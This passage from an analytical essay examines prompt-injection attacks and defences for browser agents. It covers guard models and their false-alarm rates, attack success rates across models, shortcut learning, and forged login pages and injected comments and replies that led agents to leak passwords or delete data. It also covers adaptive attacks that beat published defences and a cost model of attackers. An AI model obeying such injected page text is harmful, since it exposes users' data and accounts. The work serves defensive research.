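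WARD rarely disrupts ordinary work. In 802 WebArena tasks with no attacks, its smaller version raised false alarms on about 20 of a GPT-4o agent's 7,605 steps (0.26%), and the agent completed about three fewer tasks as a result. The larger version of an earlier guard, WebAgentGuard, raised false alarms on 13.1% of steps.

Even at a rate of 0.26%, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. A million ordinary pages would produce about 2,600 false alarms, while the survey's figure implies that eight would contain injections. Nearly half of WARD's training examples were hostile, a far higher share than on the real web. Developers could require stronger evidence before WARD stops a task, but it might then miss some attacks.

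### Reading risky regions more closely

WebSentinel, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, involves no new training. It uses a list of risky regions written by the researchers, with eight kinds of item: pop-ups, forms, duplicated page elements, comments, emails, messages, problem reports on GitLab, and code that alters pixels. Software finds most of these by looking for patterns in the page's code. GPT-4o looks for pop-ups, because they vary too much for code patterns, which found only 1% of them in one test.

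GPT-4o then examines each item together with the relevant parts of the surrounding page. It checks whether the item duplicates something already on the page, requests sensitive information without a good reason, or is meant to pressure the reader. Some kinds of item get further checks, such as whether a pop-up forces the visitor to leave the site.

WebSentinel correctly classified 99.1% of pages, compared with 87.1% for the best existing method. To find out why, the researchers removed parts of the system and tested it on attacks that add or duplicate form fields.

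| What GPT-4o examined | Attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| Each risky item with the surrounding page | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| The whole page at once | 62.3% | 39.5% |
| Each risky item alone | 49.7% | 54.8% |

The list of regions is a layout prior that makes the model read regions that might be hostile more closely, the opposite of banner blindness. The table suggests that this closer reading is valuable and that the model needs the rest of the page to make sense of those regions. For example, an address form is normal at checkout but odd in the middle of a news story.

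Each kind of item on the list matches an attack in the test, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker uses a part of the page that isn't on the list, such as a banner ad or a product description. Eve's review would be examined only if the shop's code resembled one of the comment patterns. A genuine recall notice in a pop-up would get a fair reading, but its urgent wording might count against it.

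### How often current models still obey

A layout prior can only prevent attacks that would otherwise have worked. Developers report attack success rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 results for attacks on browser agents.

| Model | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
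| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from one success in 148. Not all later models did as well. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports a 31% rate without safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8, which professional testers attacked in 129 web environments. Anthropic then reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. In a test by the security company Gray Swan that isn't limited to browsing, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

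These percentages aren't directly comparable, because tests use different attacks and count success differently. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 without extra safeguards, given earlier, was 3.8% of the attacks that reached the model. The percentages may also be out of date, since Anthropic has released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. But attacks clearly succeed less often against newer models, which weakens the case for a layout prior. If skipping certain regions halved the number of attacks an agent meets, the attack success rate might fall by 40 percentage points for Opus 4.6 without safeguards, but only by about a third of a point for Mythos Preview. Both agents would miss the same number of recall notices and delivery charges.

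In the example of Alice's bow, the agent should read the ad slot when fewer than 4% of attacks work. Attacks on Opus 4.6 work more often than that even with its safeguards, while attacks on Mythos Preview work far less often even without any. A layout prior is therefore most useful for small, cheap or older models, which many people will keep using.

A model may get better at resisting typical injections without getting better at judging who has authority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was the company's most robust so far on an outside test of indirect injection. In a separate audit of its behavior, however, it accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The audit wasn't about web pages, so this evidence is indirect.

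### "Right column" or "wrong author"

A model learns whatever pattern predicts the right answer in its training examples, even if its developers intended a different one. Researchers call such an unintended pattern a shortcut. For example, a developer may want an agent to learn that advertisers have no authority to direct it, but if the ads in the examples are always in the right column, the agent may instead learn that text in the right column is hostile.

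Suppose a training set contains 500 hostile and 500 harmless pieces of text, with 95% of the hostile ones in the right column and 95% of the harmless ones in the main column. A model that uses only the column classifies 950 of the 1,000 correctly. Only the other 50 show that the column doesn't determine whether text is hostile, and the model may learn them as exceptions.

An agent with this shortcut makes two mistakes. It ignores the shop's own delivery charges if they are in the right column, and it trusts Eve's review because it's in the main one. Tests would reveal neither mistake if the test pages had the same layout as the training pages. People in the layout-swap experiment made a similar error at first but soon adjusted. A deployed model usually can't adjust, although it may notice an unusual layout if it has seen many.

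Part of the WARD study suggests that what a guard learns about attacks in one kind of region doesn't carry over completely to another. Cao and colleagues trained some versions of the smaller guard on only half of the data. The version trained on attacks only in users' content, such as comments and emails, caught 81.2% of the attacks in the pop-up collection. The version trained on attacks only in inserted items, such as pop-ups and banners, caught all of the attacks in that collection, but only 76.5% of those in a collection that includes emails and messages. With both kinds of training, the guard caught at least 98.7% in each collection.

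Location may not be the whole explanation, because the two halves of the data also differed in other ways. One used real websites and the other used imitations, and hostile emails are written differently from hostile banners. The fully trained guard also did well on plain text, which has no page layout to rely on. When Cao and colleagues tested it on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, 3.2% of attacks got past it, compared with 45.7% for the best of three other defences. This suggests that it learned more than which parts of a page to distrust. But a low attack success rate doesn't rule out that it flags too much harmless text in that unfamiliar format.

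WARD pairs hostile text with harmless text, which prevents the crudest shortcut but doesn't separate where text appears from who wrote it. Users wrote all the comments in its data, wherever they appear on the page. Wang and colleagues' *AdInject* experiment moved an ad around the page while keeping its author the same. Neither can show whether a model responds to authorship itself.

### A test that swaps places and authors

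Researchers could separate the effect of a sentence's position from the effect of its author by varying the two independently. Suppose Alice asks an agent to order a bow from a shop whose page has two columns, and the page includes the sentence "To order this bow, use the form at this address." If the shop wrote the sentence, the agent has to follow it to do what Alice asked, but if a customer wrote it, following it sends her details to a stranger. The researchers would show the same sentence in each column, once as the shop's notice and once as a customer's review, which gives four versions of the page, or cells.

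| Author and place | Correct response | Agent that distrusts the right column | Agent that judges by authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, main column | Follow | Follows | Follows |
| Shop, right column | Follow | Ignores | Follows |
| Customer, main column | Don't follow | Follows | Doesn't follow |
| Customer, right column | Don't follow | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |

Both agents respond correctly in the top and bottom rows, but they respond differently in the middle rows. If the training pages and the ordinary test pages all resemble the top and bottom rows, the agents will get identical scores.

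The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent follows the customer's sentence. To measure missed information, the researchers would rerun the four versions with a useful fact in place of the instruction, such as that the bow comes without a string. Alice would ask what else she needs to buy, and the researchers would count how often the agent leaves out the string. This second measurement would identify an agent that has learned to ignore customers altogether, because such an agent would miss the customer's fact in both columns, even though it would never follow the customer's instruction. An agent that understands authority would use the fact, perhaps after checking it, and refuse the instruction.

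Two numbers summarise how much place and authorship each affect whether the agent follows the sentence:

effect of place = ½ × [(shop, main − shop, right) + (customer, main − customer, right)]

effect of authorship = ½ × [(shop, main − customer, main) + (shop, right − customer, right)]

Suppose the agent follows the sentence in 90%, 60%, 30% and 5% of runs, in the order of the table. The effect of place is ½ × (30 + 25) = 27.5 percentage points, and the effect of authorship is ½ × (60 + 55) = 57.5 points. This agent has learned to judge mostly by authorship, but it still follows a customer's sentence in the main column in 30% of runs, which is far too often.

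The agent needs evidence of who wrote the sentence, and it should be the kind a real page provides, such as a reviewer's name or the structure of the code. The colours, borders and wording should stay the same when the author changes, or the agent may respond to those instead. An agent that reads the accessibility tree may be able to detect a column only from the order of the text, so the researchers would have to change the order as well as the appearance.

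Testing the strongest models would take many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 1% to 3%, the researchers would need about 770 runs in each of the two cells they compare. Missed information may be easier to measure, because an agent that skips the right column will miss facts there in a large share of runs, even if it rarely obeys attacks.

Developers could also train the model on swapped pages that put hostile and harmless text from every kind of author in every region. They would need to hold some layouts out of training and test the model on those. Otherwise it might just learn a longer list of dangerous regions and still appear to take into account who wrote the text.

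## Attackers who imitate or enter trusted regions

The last premise in the case for copying people is that attackers cannot easily move into regions the agent still reads. They can try by imitation or by entry. Imitation means making hostile content look like the site's own. An advertiser might style a banner as a notice from Alice's shop, or a criminal might copy the whole shop. Entry means getting hostile content into the main column through a channel the site provides, such as a review, a forum post or a seller's listing. Eve's attack is an example of entry, since it is an actual review and doesn't have to imitate one.

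An attacker can imitate a trusted region to fool an agent that judges regions by their appearance, or place content inside one to fool an agent that judges them by their position. A sponsored hotel listing that looks like the ordinary search results and sits among them can fool either kind of agent.

### How advertisers responded to banner blindness

Advertisers had a similar problem when people stopped looking at banners. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Native Advertising* (2019), people clicked on only about 0.05% of display ads such as banners and pop-ups, and 30% of internet users had an ad blocker. Publishers and advertisers turned to native advertising, paid content that matches the look and tone of whatever surrounds it. On a news site, a native ad shares the newsroom's web address and may use its font. Many publishers set up their own studios to write these ads.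 By 2015–2016, 92% of the most-visited online news sites carried them.

*Native advertising in online news* describes randomised experiments in which a native ad, which is disguised as content, got more clicks than a display ad in the same position on the page. Advertisers have to weigh those clicks against brand recognition, but attackers usually have no brand to promote, so this trade-off doesn't deter them.

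Most readers don't recognise native ads, even labelled ones. Wojdynski and Evans tested this in two experiments, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In the first, 242 people saw a page with one ordinary story and one native ad, and only 17 (7%) identified the ad. People were seven times more likely to recognise the ad when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used a phrase such as "brand voice" or "presented by".

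In the second experiment, which used an eye tracker, 17% of people recognised the ad. The label was seen by 40% of people when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the bottom. One possible explanation is that people have learned to skip the top of a page because banners appear there. If so, banner blindness led people to miss the label that would have identified the ad.

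*The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) repeated the test with a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most of them read a Bank of America ad about mobile banking, laid out as an article from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or Vox. The labels ranged from "partner content" in pale grey to large text on a red background calling the article a paid advertisement. Well-designed labels helped, but fewer than one person in ten recognised the ad. Those who did thought less of the publisher, which gives publishers a reason to keep labels discreet. The paper cites evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that the ads were too easy to recognise.

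People can get better at this. *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, by Amazeen and Muddiman, also found low recognition, but raised it with a form of inoculation (generally, warning people in advance about a kind of persuasion). Practice may help too. In *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), 152 regular Instagram users scrolled through an imitation feed of 21 ordinary posts and 8 sponsored ones while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their eyes paused an average of 6.5 times on an ordinary post and 5.0 times on a sponsored one. When people noticed the "sponsored" label or the ad's button early, they often lost interest in the rest of the post, which the researchers call "native ad blindness". People seem to be learning to recognize ads by the label, as they once did by the banner's shape, but this only works if the advertiser has labelled the ad.

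### What regulators require

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers an ad deceptive if people can't readily identify it as an ad, even if everything it says about the product is true. The more closely an ad resembles the site's own content in format and topic, the more likely it is to need a clear label. When the FTC (2015) announced this policy, it explained that knowing something is an ad affects whether people want to read it and how much they believe it.

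A single article can contain content from different authors, as in one of the regulator's examples. A fitness magazine publishes an unsponsored article about beautiful places to visit, and a hotel then pays to add a photo of its resort as the twenty-first picture. The photo probably needs an advertising label, though the rest of the article doesn't. An agent that assigned a single author to the whole article would treat the photo as the magazine's own choice.

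The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more detail. Under Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, online platforms must mark each advertisement prominently and identify the person or company on whose behalf it appears and whoever paid for it. Most of the Act has applied since February 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An agent could make good use of these details because they are facts about authorship.

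However, a platform doesn't always know who has paid for a post. Large platforms have to let users declare that their own posts are commercial, but influencers frequently fail to do so, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*. MLex's *EU online commerce law must force clear labeling of influencer marketing* (2026) reports that 15 advocacy groups asked the EU in July 2026 to make platforms label influencer marketing clearly. Someone planning to steal card numbers has even less reason to declare anything. The absence of a "Sponsored" label is therefore poor evidence that a region is trustworthy, even though the label is good evidence that a region is an ad.

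### A forged login on a copied page

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to imitation. They copied 80 real web pages, including travel and shopping pages, and added a pop-up linking to a false login page to each copy. They then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages, such as finding or comparing information, along with made-up personal details. The attack succeeded if the agent entered any of the sensitive details on the false login page.

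Agents running in Browser Use followed the link in 93% of runs on average across four models, and gave up personal details in 86%. Each of the 80 pages worked against every model at least once in nine attempts. When GPT-4o was tested in three agent programs, the attack succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to fill in the form after following the link. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents that are good at finishing tasks are more vulnerable to this attack because they treat the login as one more step.

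These rates are high, but they don't show how much the imitation contributed, because the study didn't test the same pop-up on a page that looked unlike a real site. Most of the models tested are also well behind the best current ones. The researchers report that existing defences reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

The pop-ups had a close button, so a person or agent that habitually closes every pop-up would probably have escaped. But the attacker controls the whole copied page and could just as easily put the link in the main column. Closing pop-ups would then give no protection, since the agent has to read the main column to do anything on the page.

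### Comments and replies

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) examines how attackers can enter trusted regions. It presents an automated testing system that looks for places on a site where an outsider can write and an agent will read. The researchers ran the system on closed test versions of a site for managing software projects, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. An attacker needed only an ordinary user account to place an attack on the first three.

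Replies and comments were the most effective placement on all three sites. New forum posts were largely ineffective because other posts soon buried them and the agent never saw them. A reply to something the agent is already going to read doesn't have this problem. Eve's review has the same advantage because it is attached to the bow that Alice's agent is considering.

The researchers attempted each of several goals five times against an agent running on GPT-4o. On the forum, the agent gave away its user's password four times. On the marketplace, it deleted a competing seller's listing three times. In two attempts, a reply on the marketplace led the agent to sign in to the separate database tool and delete a table.

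For one goal on the software site, Syros and colleagues compared ways of choosing where to put the attack. Choosing at random never worked, mostly because the attacker couldn't write in the chosen place. Using the title of a problem report didn't work either, because the text didn't fit. Attacks in the places MUZZLE selected succeeded in two of five attempts, but only with text that MUZZLE had refined. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that an attacker can use only some of a page's regions, and that even a good position isn't enough without effective text.

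Over ten attempts on each of the three sites, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for a fixed template from WASP, the set of attacks that Nikolić and colleagues strengthened before testing UCM. In one representative case on the forum, MUZZLE's whole search for an attack took about 15 minutes.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B and had no dedicated defences against injection, so current products should do better. But ready-made detectors might not help much. The researchers later ran nine of them on saved pages that contained MUZZLE's attacks. One caught 89.5% of the attacks but flagged 98.2% of clean pages, and none of the others caught more than about a third of the attacks.

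A layout prior against sidebars would not have affected any of these attacks. A prior against comments would have stopped many of them, but the agent's tasks included answering forum posts and handling problem reports, which require reading what other users have written.

### Defences that have faced only fixed attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence that the attacker knows about. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

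One of the defences, Spotlighting, uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. As few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks did. For Meta SecAlign, a successor to the SecAlign training method described earlier, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The researchers also tested four detectors, which try to recognise an attack before the model acts on it. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a public competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence they were given.

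Attackers don't always need to know how a defence works to get past it. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. Attacks that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

None of the 12 defences uses page layout, so these figures don't measure how often an adaptive attack would beat FocusAgent or Prismata. They do suggest caution about both systems' near-zero attack success rates, which were measured against a few fixed banners and pop-ups. When software hides a region without reading it, no wording inside the region can get past the software, so an adaptive attacker has to move to another region. A test that leaves every attack in the sidebar therefore mostly measures whether the agent skips the sidebar. A fair test of a layout prior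 would tell the attacker which regions the agent skips, let the attacker use any region open to an ordinary user or advertiser, and report the success rate for the attacker's best choice of region.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than how hard it was to break. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how many real attackers would make the effort.

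### A model of attackers' costs

An example with invented numbers illustrates what happens when attacks take more effort. Suppose 100 attackers are considering an attack on shopping agents, and their expected gains, before costs, are spread evenly from $0 to $10. Placing an attack in a sidebar costs $1, and placing it in the main column costs $8. Each attacker chooses the cheapest placement that works and attacks only if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

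If agents read the whole page, the 90 attackers who expect to gain more than $1 attack from the sidebar. If agents skip sidebars, only the 20 who expect to gain more than $8 still attack. But if agents also start to trust the main column more and obey hostile text there twice as often, every attacker's expected gain doubles. The 60 attackers who would have expected more than $4 now expect more than the $8 they need to break even, so they all attack.

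In general, if a placement costs c dollars and a change in trust multiplies gains by k, the number of attackers is

100 × (1 − c ÷ 10k)

with a minimum of zero. The number of attackers understates the damage, because those who remain are the ones who expect to gain most. The last column of the table adds up their expected gains. If users lose what attackers gain, it also shows the users' losses.

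| What agents do | Cheapest placement that works | Attackers | Total expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole page | Sidebar, $1 | 90 | $495 |
| Skip sidebars | Main column, $8 | 20 | $180 |
| Skip sidebars and trust the main column more | Main column, $8, with gains doubled | 60 | $840 |

In the last row, there are a third fewer attackers than at the start, but they cause about 70% more damage. An increase of about 44% in gains in the main column would cancel the whole benefit of skipping sidebars.

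An agent that skips the sidebar should remain as suspicious of the main column as it was before. It could come to trust the main column more without anyone intending it, for example by learning the "right column" shortcut in training. Developers who see attacks decrease after they start hiding sidebars might also relax their other checks.

### What it costs to reach the main column

The model's $8 is realistic for some attackers and far too high for others:

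| Attacker | Way into the main column | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site's owner | Any text on the page | Nothing extra |
| User | Review, comment or forum post | An account, and sometimes a purchase |
| Outside seller | Product name or description | A seller's account and any identity checks |
| Advertiser | Sponsored listing or native ad | The price of the ad and getting it approved |
| Criminal with no access to the site | Copy of the site | Building the copy and attracting visitors |

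Site owners placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, and an owner can move a sentence from the sidebar to the main column for free. Users who can post comments can already write in the main column. In the model, if placing an attack there cost $1.50, 85 attackers would remain after agents began to skip sidebars, down from 90. The sixth premise is therefore false for site owners and for users of any site with open comments. It is more plausible for advertisers, who would have to buy a more expensive placement or disguise the one they have.

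Making attacks harder can still be worthwhile. Security measures rarely stop everyone, and in the second row of the first table, 70 of the 90 attackers gave up when agents skipped sidebars. Most of the malicious injections Google found on the web were crude, which suggests that many of their writers wouldn't work much harder. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though skilled ones get past them.

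Some attackers will give up if agents skip sidebars, which is a good reason to skip them when the agent loses little. It is a weaker reason when the sidebar might hold a delivery charge or a recall notice, because the attackers who give up are probably those whose attacks were least likely to work. A strong model would have resisted most of those attacks anyway.

Sites and developers can also make attacks in the main column less profitable. If the shop accepts reviews only from people who have bought the bow, Eve has to buy one before she can post an attack, and the shop then has her address. Developers can reduce what attackers gain, for example by making the agent ask Alice before it pays or shares personal details. If this halved every attacker's gains in the model, the most any attacker could expect from the main column would be $5. No attacker would pay $8 for that, so the agent could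 keep reading the whole column.

### Which cues can an attacker forge?

An agent's defence can be no more reliable than the cues it uses. The attacker controls some of these cues, while the site or the browser supplies others.

| Cue | Who controls it | How easily an attacker can forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the page | The site, but users, sellers and advertisers can all get into the main column | Easily |
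| Colours, fonts and logos | Whoever designs the content | Easily |
| Absence of a "Sponsored" label | The platform, often relying on what the advertiser declares | Easily, by not declaring the ad |
| Names and headings in the surrounding code | The site's developers | Hard for a reviewer, easy for the site's owner or for a script the owner has let in |
| Record of which script wrote an element | Software that watches the page load | Hard for an outside company |
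| Web address that supplied the page or frame | The browser | Very hard |

The browser gets the web address from the connection it made, so the address doesn't depend on anything the page says. An ad in its own frame can use the shop's colours and logo, but the browser still records that the frame came from an advertising company. Position and style offer no such protection, so the earlier rule for appearance should cover both, allowing them to lower an agent's trust in a region but never raise it.

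Hard-to-forge evidence can still be too coarse to show who wrote a region. A native ad written by a newspaper's advertising studio has the newspaper's address, just as Eve's review has the shop's. Prismata and UCM use the page's structure to tell such authors apart. Eve can't change that structure from a review form, but a dishonest site owner can.

The address is more useful against copied sites. A criminal can copy everything the shop displays, but the copy has to sit at a different address. Password managers therefore offer a saved password only at the address where the user saved it. An agent could follow the same rule with Alice's password, however convincing the page looks. The rule wouldn't protect her name or phone number, which she may want the agent to enter on sites it has never visited. It also wouldn't prevent harm on the genuine site. Syros and colleagues point out that an agent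 can do damage without bypassing any of the browser's controls, by misusing actions the user has already allowed.

A shop could give the browser better evidence by serving its reviews from a separate address, inside a frame. The browser would then keep the reviews apart from the purchase button, and an agent could treat everything in the frame as written by strangers, wherever it appeared on the page. Eve could still lie about the bow, but she couldn't make her review pass for a message from the shop by changing how it looks. The agent would still need to read the frame, however, and a browser that hid every frame served from another address, as in Google's design for Chrome, would also hide the reviews Alice asked for.
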